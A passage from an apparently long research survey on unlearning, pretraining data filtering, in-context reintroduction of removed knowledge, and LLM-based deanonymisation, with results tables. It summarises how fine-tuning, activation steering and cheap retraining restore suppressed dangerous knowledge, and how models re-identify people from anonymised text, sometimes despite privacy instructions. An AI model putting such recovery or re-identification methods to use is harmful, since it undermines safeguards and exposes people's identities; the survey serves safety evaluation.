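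They also tried changing the question instead of the weights, by translating it or putting solved examples before it. They report increases in accuracy of up to 1,750%, but the largest was from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still lower than guessing would give. These changes recovered some of the knowledge, but less than training, which recovered nearly all of it.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning is any better than refusal training. They applied both to Zephyr for the same dangerous topics, then trained each version on ten examples from the retain domain. They counted the option the model rated most likely as its answer, so a refusal could not be mistaken for ignorance. The unprotected model scored 64.4%, and the last column gives the share of the lost points that each version regained after this training.

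| Protection | Biology score | After ten examples | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

RMU was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training. Łucki and colleagues brought an RMU-trained model's score back to 64.7% by altering its activations while it ran, without changing its weights. This method can't add knowledge to a model, so the knowledge must have remained intact.

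RMU's noise appears only once the model recognises that a text belongs to the dangerous domain targeted for unlearning, so it works like a refusal inside the network. Although the method is called unlearning, the model still has the knowledge and has learned to block it.

Most of these attacks require access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model. Li and colleagues designed the method for companies that keep their weights private, and themselves found that fine-tuning removes the protection. Shallow unlearning can still hinder an attacker who uses a chat service, but it offers very little protection in a model that anyone can download.

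### Why forgotten knowledge returns so fast

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the geometry of activations. Across many texts, activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Those few directions carry what many texts have in common. Unlearning mostly changes the model along them, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change.

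Under a simplified, linear model of training, they derive the share of the change that T steps of retraining will reverse along direction k:

Recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−a·σₖ²·T)

σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and a is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the second. This would also explain why unrelated text works, since nearly any text exercises the dominant directions.

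The obvious fix is to unlearn along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues' method, MCU, removes the dominant directions from the loss. An earlier method, Sondej and Yang's CIR, removes them from each training update. Both can be added to an unlearning method such as RMU or MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The researchers repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell shows accuracy on V before and after retraining on T.

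| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

After retraining, a model treated with the best combination still scores within 7 points of guessing, and the treatment lowers its general knowledge score by less than 2 points. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Without CIR, MCU lowered MLP Breaking's scores after retraining by only 1 to 4 points.

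Another example of progress since 2024 is JensUn, a method reported in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). After further fine-tuning, a model unlearned with JensUn answered 3% of the forgotten questions, compared with 23% for RMU. In a harder test on a single topic, retraining the model on up to 10 of 20 forgotten questions brought back at most one of the remaining answers.

However, resistance to one attack may not last. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method built to withstand fine-tuning. After trying many more training settings than usual, they recovered as much knowledge as they would have from the original model. Xiao and colleagues also leave open whether jailbreaks or compressing the model's weights could revive what their method suppresses.

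*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) suggests that lasting removal is unusual. It classifies unlearning by whether retraining can reverse it and whether it damages the rest of the model. After a single deletion request, the damage was small and retraining usually restored the knowledge. After up to 100 requests in a row, as a company handling privacy complaints might receive, some models' performance collapsed on everything. Some of those collapses were permanent, but retraining completely reversed others, even where prompts and jailbreaks had recovered nothing. Only one case of unlearning seemed both permanent and confined to the target.

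### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Another approach is to discard the old weights and train a new model by *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to show how little a model's outputs reveal about what it knows. They trained a small model on English and Korean and an identical one on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same.

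The bilingual model now behaved as if it had completely forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model, which had never seen it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, was as slow as the English-only model.

A fresh student can learn only from what its teacher shows, so knowledge that the teacher hides doesn't reach it. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned first and distilled afterwards, and in several cases the student was nearly as slow to relearn as a model trained on filtered data. To save computation, they also tried starting the student from partly damaged weights:

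θ_student = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0, the student is the unlearned model, and with α and β both at 1, the student starts from scratch. A higher α made the student more resistant but took longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data using 60% to 80% of the computation, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels.

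Those results come from models with 100 million parameters and cleanly separated skills. When the method was tested on the WMDP questions with a 2-billion-parameter model, it again slowed relearning, but the model's general-knowledge score fell by about 5 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. More than half the compute needed to train a new model is a lot to use for unlearning alone. But many developers already distill large models into ones that are cheaper to run, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little compute to that process.

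### Do larger models forget less?

Larger models memorise more. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes on invented biographies and fitted the results to s = C·Nᵅ, where s is a memorisation score and N is the number of parameters. The exponent was 0.269 for repeating an answer word for word and 0.111 for answering a reworded question. Until scores near their maximum, a model with ten times as many parameters would therefore score about 1.9 times as high on the first measure and 1.3 times as high on the second.

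After unlearning with either of the two methods tested, the difference in forget scores between model sizes mostly disappeared, while larger models kept more of their knowledge of the retain domain. If this held generally, unlearning would work better on larger models.

There are two reasons for caution. The models learned the biographies through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found such facts easier to remove. Also, the scores measure the models' answers immediately after unlearning, not how much knowledge a little retraining would restore. A large model and a small one could give equally poor answers while the large one retains more hidden knowledge.

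Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, come closer to testing for hidden knowledge. They trained four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters to forget either the Harry Potter books or a group of US senators, then asked about them plainly and in a more authoritative tone. For Harry Potter, the relative gain from the authoritative tone fell with model size, with correlations of −0.92 and −0.96 for the two unlearning methods. For the senators, the gain rose with model size under one method (+0.87) and showed almost no trend under the other (−0.12).

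With only four models, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant by the usual standard. Only one of these does, and it largely reflects the choice of measure. The change of tone added between 15.7 and 17.0 points of recall to every model, but the smallest started from 4.3% and the largest from 16.0%, so a similar gain is much larger in relative terms for the smallest model. In absolute terms, the two larger models recalled more of the material that unlearning was meant to remove, though they could probably recall more of it before unlearning too.

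Growth in capability doesn't explain these failures well. Doshi and Stickland restored the knowledge of an unlearned model with 8 billion parameters in about 20 minutes on a single chip, and the model was no more capable than it had been before the unlearning. A language barrier or a cipher fails when a better model comes along, but shallow unlearning can fail on the same model it was applied to, because that model never lost the knowledge.

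These studies don't settle whether a model's size affects how much hidden knowledge there is to recover or how quickly it returns. Repeating Deeb and Roger's test on pretrained facts across one family of models, from small to very large, would answer this. The most thorough remedy, distillation into a fresh model, takes a fraction of the compute needed for retraining, but that amount still grows with model size.

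## Does it work better to keep knowledge out of the training data?

*Pretraining data filtering* removes text on a dangerous subject before training starts. It is meant to leave the model with no hidden knowledge of the subject that retraining could restore. This safeguard still depends on the model's ignorance, so it fails if the model learns the subject some other way. But general progress is less of a threat to it, because getting better at languages and ciphers doesn't teach a model how to grow a particular virus.

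Several teams have found that filtering makes more difference to larger models. This is the best evidence against the idea that every safeguard that relies on a model's ignorance weakens with scale. But researchers have also undone filtering for less than $100 of computing. The two findings are compatible because filtering can have a large effect on a model and still be cheap to undo.

### Filtering whole documents

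O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with the WMDP biology questions from the unlearning studies. Their filter worked in three steps:

1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject.
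2. Software searched all the training documents for those terms and let through any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous subject.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every document the search had flagged. This version filters by a word list alone, a method that fails easily in a chat service. It works better on training data because the people who wrote the documents weren't trying to get past it, and because wrongly removing a document does little harm.

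The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when they rated each answer without seeing the other options. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

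Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless encyclopedia articles also left their biology scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a leading method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous text. Training on ordinary web pages had similarly undone the unlearning method RMU.

Filtering seems to work better for some problems than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which requires no rare facts, or willingness to help with a harmful request.

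### Filtering single tokens

If a document about farming contains two sentences on a dangerous virus, a document filter must keep or remove the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

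Only 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens at all. In the documents that their document filter removed, only about half the tokens were medical. Their token filter worked as follows:

1. They labelled a sample of text token by token, using features inside an existing model that respond to medical content.
2. They trained a small classifier on these labels. It used the context on both sides of each token, since "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.
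3. They ran the classifier over all the training text.
4. They then either *masked* the medical tokens, so that the model could read them as context but did not learn to predict them, or *removed* them by putting a placeholder in their place.

For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

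After some refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though it knew very little about medicine. It did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think that it learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. In terms of h = c(1 − r), token removal lowered c and made r easier to raise.

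The filter has to run from early in training. Starting it 40% of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford express the effect of filtering as an *effective compute slowdown*. Suppose a developer uses an amount of computing C to train a filtered model, which then reaches a certain loss on medical text. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) An unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with a smaller amount, C_b. The slowdown is

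S = C / C_b

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing (S was more than 7,000). With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth (S was about 30). S grew with model size for both kinds of filter.

S compares two models trained from scratch, so it doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much computing to put the knowledge back.

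The figure of 7,000 is also less certain than the smaller figure for document filtering, because it depends on extending a fitted line beyond the data. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so computing grew with the square of the number of parameters. An unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the computing would therefore have about 22 million parameters, well below the smallest model they tested. For document filtering, the matching unfiltered model would have about 330 million parameters, which is within the range they tested.

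Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more document filtering reduced its ability in the removed subjects, which included cybersecurity and nuclear physics, while its ability in the subjects it was meant to keep held steady. They suggest that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn facts specific to a subject, which they can't learn if the developer has removed them.

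Keeping knowledge out of the training data depends on the developer finding the right text. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, their filtered models did as well on the removed subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85% of its training. Their own method stores what a model learns about each subject in a separate module that the developer can switch off. With half the labels missing, models trained this way did only as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training.

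### Suppressing a subject during training

A developer can also use the removed documents to train the model against the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with gradient ascent, the unlearning method that can also ruin the rest of a finished model's knowledge. They used it in small doses throughout pretraining:

1. They ranked the training documents by how medical they were and removed the top ones, up to 20% of all tokens.
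2. From these they set aside the most medical documents, which made up 5% of all tokens.
3. They pretrained the model on the remaining text, and after every 50 steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the documents they had set aside.

The ordinary steps probably limit the damage, because they keep teaching the model useful predictions about everything else. The researchers had to keep separate running averages of past updates for the two kinds of step. When both kinds shared the same averages, suppression looked much stronger at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

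To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
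| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Undoing DETER took about 3 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. Adding RMU to a filtered model multiplied the number of tokens needed by only 1.3 to 1.5 at every size. Rathi and Radford used RMU in place of filtering and found that undoing it in a 1.8-billion-parameter model took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing token removal.

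The trend for DETER is steep, but it comes from four models, each pretrained once, and the largest had a weaker suppression setting. The 2.09 million tokens are also only about 0.010% of the largest model's pretraining data, and a single modern AI chip could process them in under a minute.

The token counts may understate how long it takes to restore actual medical knowledge. The unfiltered models were trained on web pages, so some of their improvement during fine-tuning probably came from adapting to the style of medical papers. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem in their unlearning tests by giving the original model the same retraining. At the end of a longer attack on the two largest models, DETER's models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered ones, though by then they were no worse than models trained with token filtering.

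### Cheap recovery in protein models

The clearest evidence on how hard it is to undo filtering comes from models trained on proteins instead of human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden ones much as a text model learns to predict words. Developers often release these models for anyone to download, and some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

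*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares protein language models trained with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins raised the loss on them by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.173 in the largest, where the filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability. Loss on other proteins hardly changed.

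The result is narrower than it sounds because about 78% of the difference in the largest model came from a single family, the retroviruses. The unfiltered models were best at predicting that family, so filtering had the most room to reduce performance there.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had left out. In the most expensive case, the 3-billion-parameter model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79.

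Larger models take more computing to restore, partly because they need more computing to process each token. Between the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the computing needed to restore them rose by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 6. The larger model takes about 4 times as much computing per token, which could account for the whole increase.

### The gap, the level and the cost of recovery

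Filtering can become more effective by one measure while the filtered models become more knowledgeable. Suppose that loss on the removed subject falls with computing C as A·C^(−α) for unfiltered models and as B·C^(−β) for filtered ones. Finding the computing at which an unfiltered model matches a filtered one gives

S = (B/A)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α)

The slowdown grows with compute whenever β is smaller than α, which is what Rathi and Radford found. But the filtered model's loss keeps falling as long as β is above zero. With made-up values of 0.10 for α and 0.05 for β, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger, while the unfiltered model's loss falls by 37% and the filtered model's by 21%.

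The same thing happens in practice with protein models. Maiwald and colleagues compared the models' predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. A large filtered model predicts these effects less well than an unfiltered model of the same size, but it can still do better than a small filtered one. Filtering slows the growth of c but doesn't stop it, and harm depends on the absolute level of c.

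The effort needed to restore the knowledge depends on how it is measured. The next table uses figures from *DETER* to compare the 1,030-million-parameter model with the 113-million-parameter one. A value of 2 would mean that the larger model took twice as much effort.

| How to count the cost | Document filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuning tokens as a share of pretraining tokens | 0.08 | 0.6 |
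| Computing for fine-tuning | 7 | 49 |

With document filtering alone, the number of tokens needed to undo the filtering fell slightly, their share of pretraining fell to about a twelfth, and the computing needed rose sevenfold. The same experiment could therefore be used to argue that filtering becomes easier or harder to undo, depending on the measure. Even DETER became easier to undo when measured as a share of pretraining.

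Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from differences in how much pretraining text the models received. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text and found that they needed a smaller share of pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount and found that the share rose with model size.

The last row matters most to attackers, because they pay for computing. The figure rises with model size, but from a very low starting point. If a model with 405 billion parameters needed as many tokens as the 3-billion-parameter protein model, restoring the knowledge would cost up to about $11,000 on the same assumptions. Many organisations could afford that.

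### How far these models are from the frontier

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has about 59 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and 223 times as many as the largest in Rathi and Radford's study. Training a model of that size with Rathi and Radford's ratio of text to parameters would take about 50,000 times as much computation as training their largest model. No one has published a comparable test near that scale, so applying the favourable trend to any frontier model is extrapolation.

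The benefit of filtering might not keep growing with scale. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, and the benefit would then shrink as models grew further. They suggest testing models with more than 7 billion parameters to find out.

Labelling may also get harder. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A developer training the most capable model in the world has no better model to do the labelling, and may miss passages whose relevance only the new model could detect.

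One result is somewhat reassuring. When a very aggressive filter removed much harmless text along with the medical text, larger models came closer to losing only their medical knowledge. They could apparently learn the wanted subjects from what was left. This held up to 521 million parameters, though aggressive filtering somewhat reduced performance on the wanted subjects.

### Whom does filtering protect against?

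Filtering is a strong safeguard when people can only use the model through a chat service. They can't retrain the model, and a jailbreak can't extract facts the model never learned, although users might supply those facts in the prompt. Filtering also protects a company that trains an open model on its own documents, because that training is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

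Keeping knowledge out of the training data offers much less protection against someone who has the model's weights, the missing data and some skill in machine learning. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 to run. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, because anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more at little extra cost.

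The data may be much harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert work. An attacker who already had the documents and could understand them might have less need for the model.

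This obstacle is mostly absent for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their results give some support to controlling the data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, so it could not easily make up for the missing data by learning from related viruses.

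Not all developers have adopted this kind of filtering. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data before pretraining, and leaves filters that target individual harms for future training runs. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result.

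## Can a capable model work out what it was not told?

Even if filtering leaves a model with no hidden knowledge of a dangerous subject, the model may still get the missing facts from a user's prompt or a web search, or infer them from what it knows. People also withhold other information, hoping a model can't work it out. For example, researchers remove speakers' names from interviews they publish, and developers avoid telling a model that it is being tested.

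### Removed knowledge can return through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that removing knowledge from a model, even perfectly, doesn't guarantee that the model can't use it. The knowledge can be reintroduced through *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use facts and instructions in its prompt without further training. They call this reintroduction *ununlearning*.

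In their harmless example, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer who wants no answers about tigers removes the concept so thoroughly that the model might never have learned it. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can restore the concept of a tiger in one sentence by describing a big, striped cat. The developer could prevent this by removing "striped" as well, but then the model would get worse at answering questions about zebras.

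A model trained from scratch without any mention of tigers would be just as easy to teach about them, so better unlearning can't solve the problem.

The earlier formula for harmful answers, h = c(1 − r), can show what perfect removal leaves behind. Suppose a harmful answer requires one missing fact. The model's weights hold it with probability *m*, the prompt or a search supplies it with probability *p*, and the model infers it from other knowledge with probability *i*. Let *s* be the chance that the model can use the fact once it has it. If we treat the three sources as independent, which is a simplification, then

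c = s · [1 − (1 − m)(1 − p)(1 − i)]

Perfect removal sets m to 0. If the prompt supplies the fact 90% of the time and the model never infers it, c is 0.9s. If, for illustration, s is 0.3 for a weak model and 0.9 for a strong one, c is 0.27 and 0.81 respectively, even though the developer removed the same fact from both. General progress raises s, and may raise i too.

*UnUnlearning* presents an argument without experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered models. They had another model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, so their resistance to long fine-tuning did not stop them from using information supplied there.

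This is a single demonstration, because all the models were the same size. The questions were also designed to be easy to answer with the abstract provided, so they tested reading more than expertise. O'Brien and colleagues add that people can use search tools without a model, so a model that relies on search may give them little extra help.

Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations, made the filtered models fail even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract included in the prompt. Filtered models' ability to use information they are given could also be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could connect a filtered model to a library of sensitive papers only for users it trusts.

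Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to screen prompts and replies for removed knowledge. They expect this screening to be imperfect too, because whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. They also discuss teaching a model that a subject is off limits, but a refusal can show a malicious user which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

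Nobody has to supply a fact if the training data contains enough indirect evidence for it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could put such evidence together:

1. They chose five famous cities, including Paris and Lagos, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337".
2. They wrote about 5,000 training examples per city, giving its distance or direction from known places at least 2,000 kilometres away.
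3. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on these examples.
4. They asked the model which city the code name stood for, which country it was in and what people ate there.

GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. One distance only places a city somewhere on a large circle, so the model had to combine several examples and connect the result to what it already knew about the world. It did this without seeing the examples again or writing out any reasoning, so a person monitoring its output would have had nothing to notice.

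In another task, each model saw individual flips of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could identify the coin from the answers of 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of them, it was better at answering questions about the hidden fact even though it was no better at predicting new examples like those in the training data. This suggests that GPT-4 improved at inference and not just at learning the examples. But two models are very little evidence for a trend, and the researchers note that the two may differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

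They also thought it unlikely that the models of 2024 could infer anything dangerous this way. Thousands of clear clues about Paris are much easier to use than a few vague ones about a pathogen, scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes later work in which models inferred facts about themselves. For example, after fine-tuning only on risky choices, some models could report that they were risky.

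### Indirect questions after unlearning

After unlearning, a model might fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, use this example to explain why direct questions can miss what a model still knows. They applied six unlearning methods to three models, then asked direct questions and six kinds of indirect ones. Their score is

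Forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A score of 100% means that the model no longer answers any questions correctly, and a negative score means that it does better than before. Negative preference optimization on Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% for direct questions but only 31% for questions that the model could answer by ruling out alternatives. Another method scored −55% on one kind of indirect question.

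The next table averages the scores over the six methods and, for indirect questions, over the six kinds.

| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 45% |
| Qwen3 14B | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen3 32B | 46% | 38% |

On average, indirect questions get around unlearning slightly more often in the larger models. But the rate varies far more between methods than between the models' averages, and the smallest model comes from a different family.

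Qian and colleagues also tried three ways to recover the forgotten answers without giving the model new information. Recovery was higher for indirect questions than for direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. This was true in 14 of 18 comparisons for the smallest model, 12 for the middle one and 14 for the largest, so this measure shows no trend with model size.

Two things complicate the results. The answer to an indirect question can be easier to guess, since there are far fewer continents than countries. Also, unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a model that answers correctly may be recalling a fact it still stores rather than inferring one it lacks. Repeating the test on models trained from scratch without the facts would distinguish recall from inference.

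### Why removing names is not enough

ChatGPT's name filter worked on the model's replies. Data holders more often remove names from a text before sharing it, but leave in the details that make the text useful. The names then stay hidden only if nobody can work them out from those details.

Very few details are enough to identify a person. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. A rough calculation shows why. Two sexes, 365 birthdays and about 80 birth years give 58,400 combinations. If these were equally common, a person in a ZIP code with 10,000 residents would have about an 84% chance of sharing their combination with no one else there.

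Free text seldom lists such details in a structured form, and for a long time this provided much of the protection. Someone had to read everything a person had written, notice the clues and look for a match, which was worth the effort only for important targets.

Language models can infer personal details that a writer never stated. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for personal attributes such as location, age and income. One commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 worked out that the person lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The best model scored 85% on its first guess and 95% within three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. The researchers had labelled the profiles themselves, so these scores measure agreement with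 careful human readers. Commercial anonymisation tools gave only limited protection because they left in slang and other indirect clues.

Krčo and colleagues tested 12 anonymisation tools on invented texts based on real US census records, using a language model to try to infer personal details from the anonymised text. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other details to leave fewer than five possible people. The re-identification risk was 44% when the original text gave details in standard form and 69% when it gave them in unusual forms. Most tools hardly reduced the risk from details that the text only implied. Tools built on language models generally handled unusual forms better, because they depend less on recognising a fixed format.

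### Re-identification by newer models

Newer models can work out a person's name from clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to a model with web search. The model correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

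The researchers acknowledge that people who link to their real names are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. They also tested the model on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists, for which nobody had supplied the answers, and judged that it had identified nine of the scientists. They had to check these matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them.

In a larger test, they looked for the Hacker News accounts of 987 people among about 89,000 candidates. The table shows the share of people matched when the method was strict enough for 90% or 99% of its matches to be right.

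| Method | At 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by similarity of text | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

More reasoning helped only at the stricter level, so it seems mainly to help the models tell reliable matches from doubtful ones. Lermen and colleagues point out that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, so the protection that disappeared had come mostly from the work it took to look.

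The best comparison between models comes from *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026). Wen and Li generated 822 interviews about work, based on the public details of real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. They removed names and other direct identifiers and asked 15 model configurations, some of which could search the web, who was speaking.

The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra reached 48.1% with its highest reasoning effort and 38.9% with none. The older GPT-5 Mini reached 38.7% with high effort and 24.8% with minimal effort. GPT-4.1 Mini, from 2025, reached 2.8% without search.

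Wen and Li then tested several protections on 143 of the interviews. They chose these from interviews that at least one model had solved, so the scores are much higher than for the full set. "Masked" means that software also removed places, organisations and other named things. "False details" means that the researchers replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones. In the last column, the model was told not to identify anyone.

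| Model | Names removed | Masked | False details | Privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini, no search | 11.2% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42.0% | 26.6% | 15.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 35.0% | 14.7% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal effort | 61.5% | 49.0% | 27.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 84.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 86.0% | 69.2% | 34.3% | 13.3% |
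| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 83.9% | 35.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1% | 79.0% | 46.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96.5% | 81.8% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 81.1% | 44.1% | 50.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 79.0% | 51.7% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 85.3% | 56.6% | 7.0% |

Masking reduced correct answers by more than a third for GPT-4.1 Mini with search, but by only an eighth for Kimi K3. Much of the identifying information is in ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a span of years, which masking does not remove. Adding false details worked better, though several reasoning models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still gave the right name. It also makes the text untrue, which would make it unsuitable for many uses.

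This trend with capability is fairly strong. It appears across models from several companies, and also when the same model reasons for longer. Wen and Li describe the change between GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, about 15 months apart, as a qualitative shift. Their comparison exaggerates the change a little, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new.

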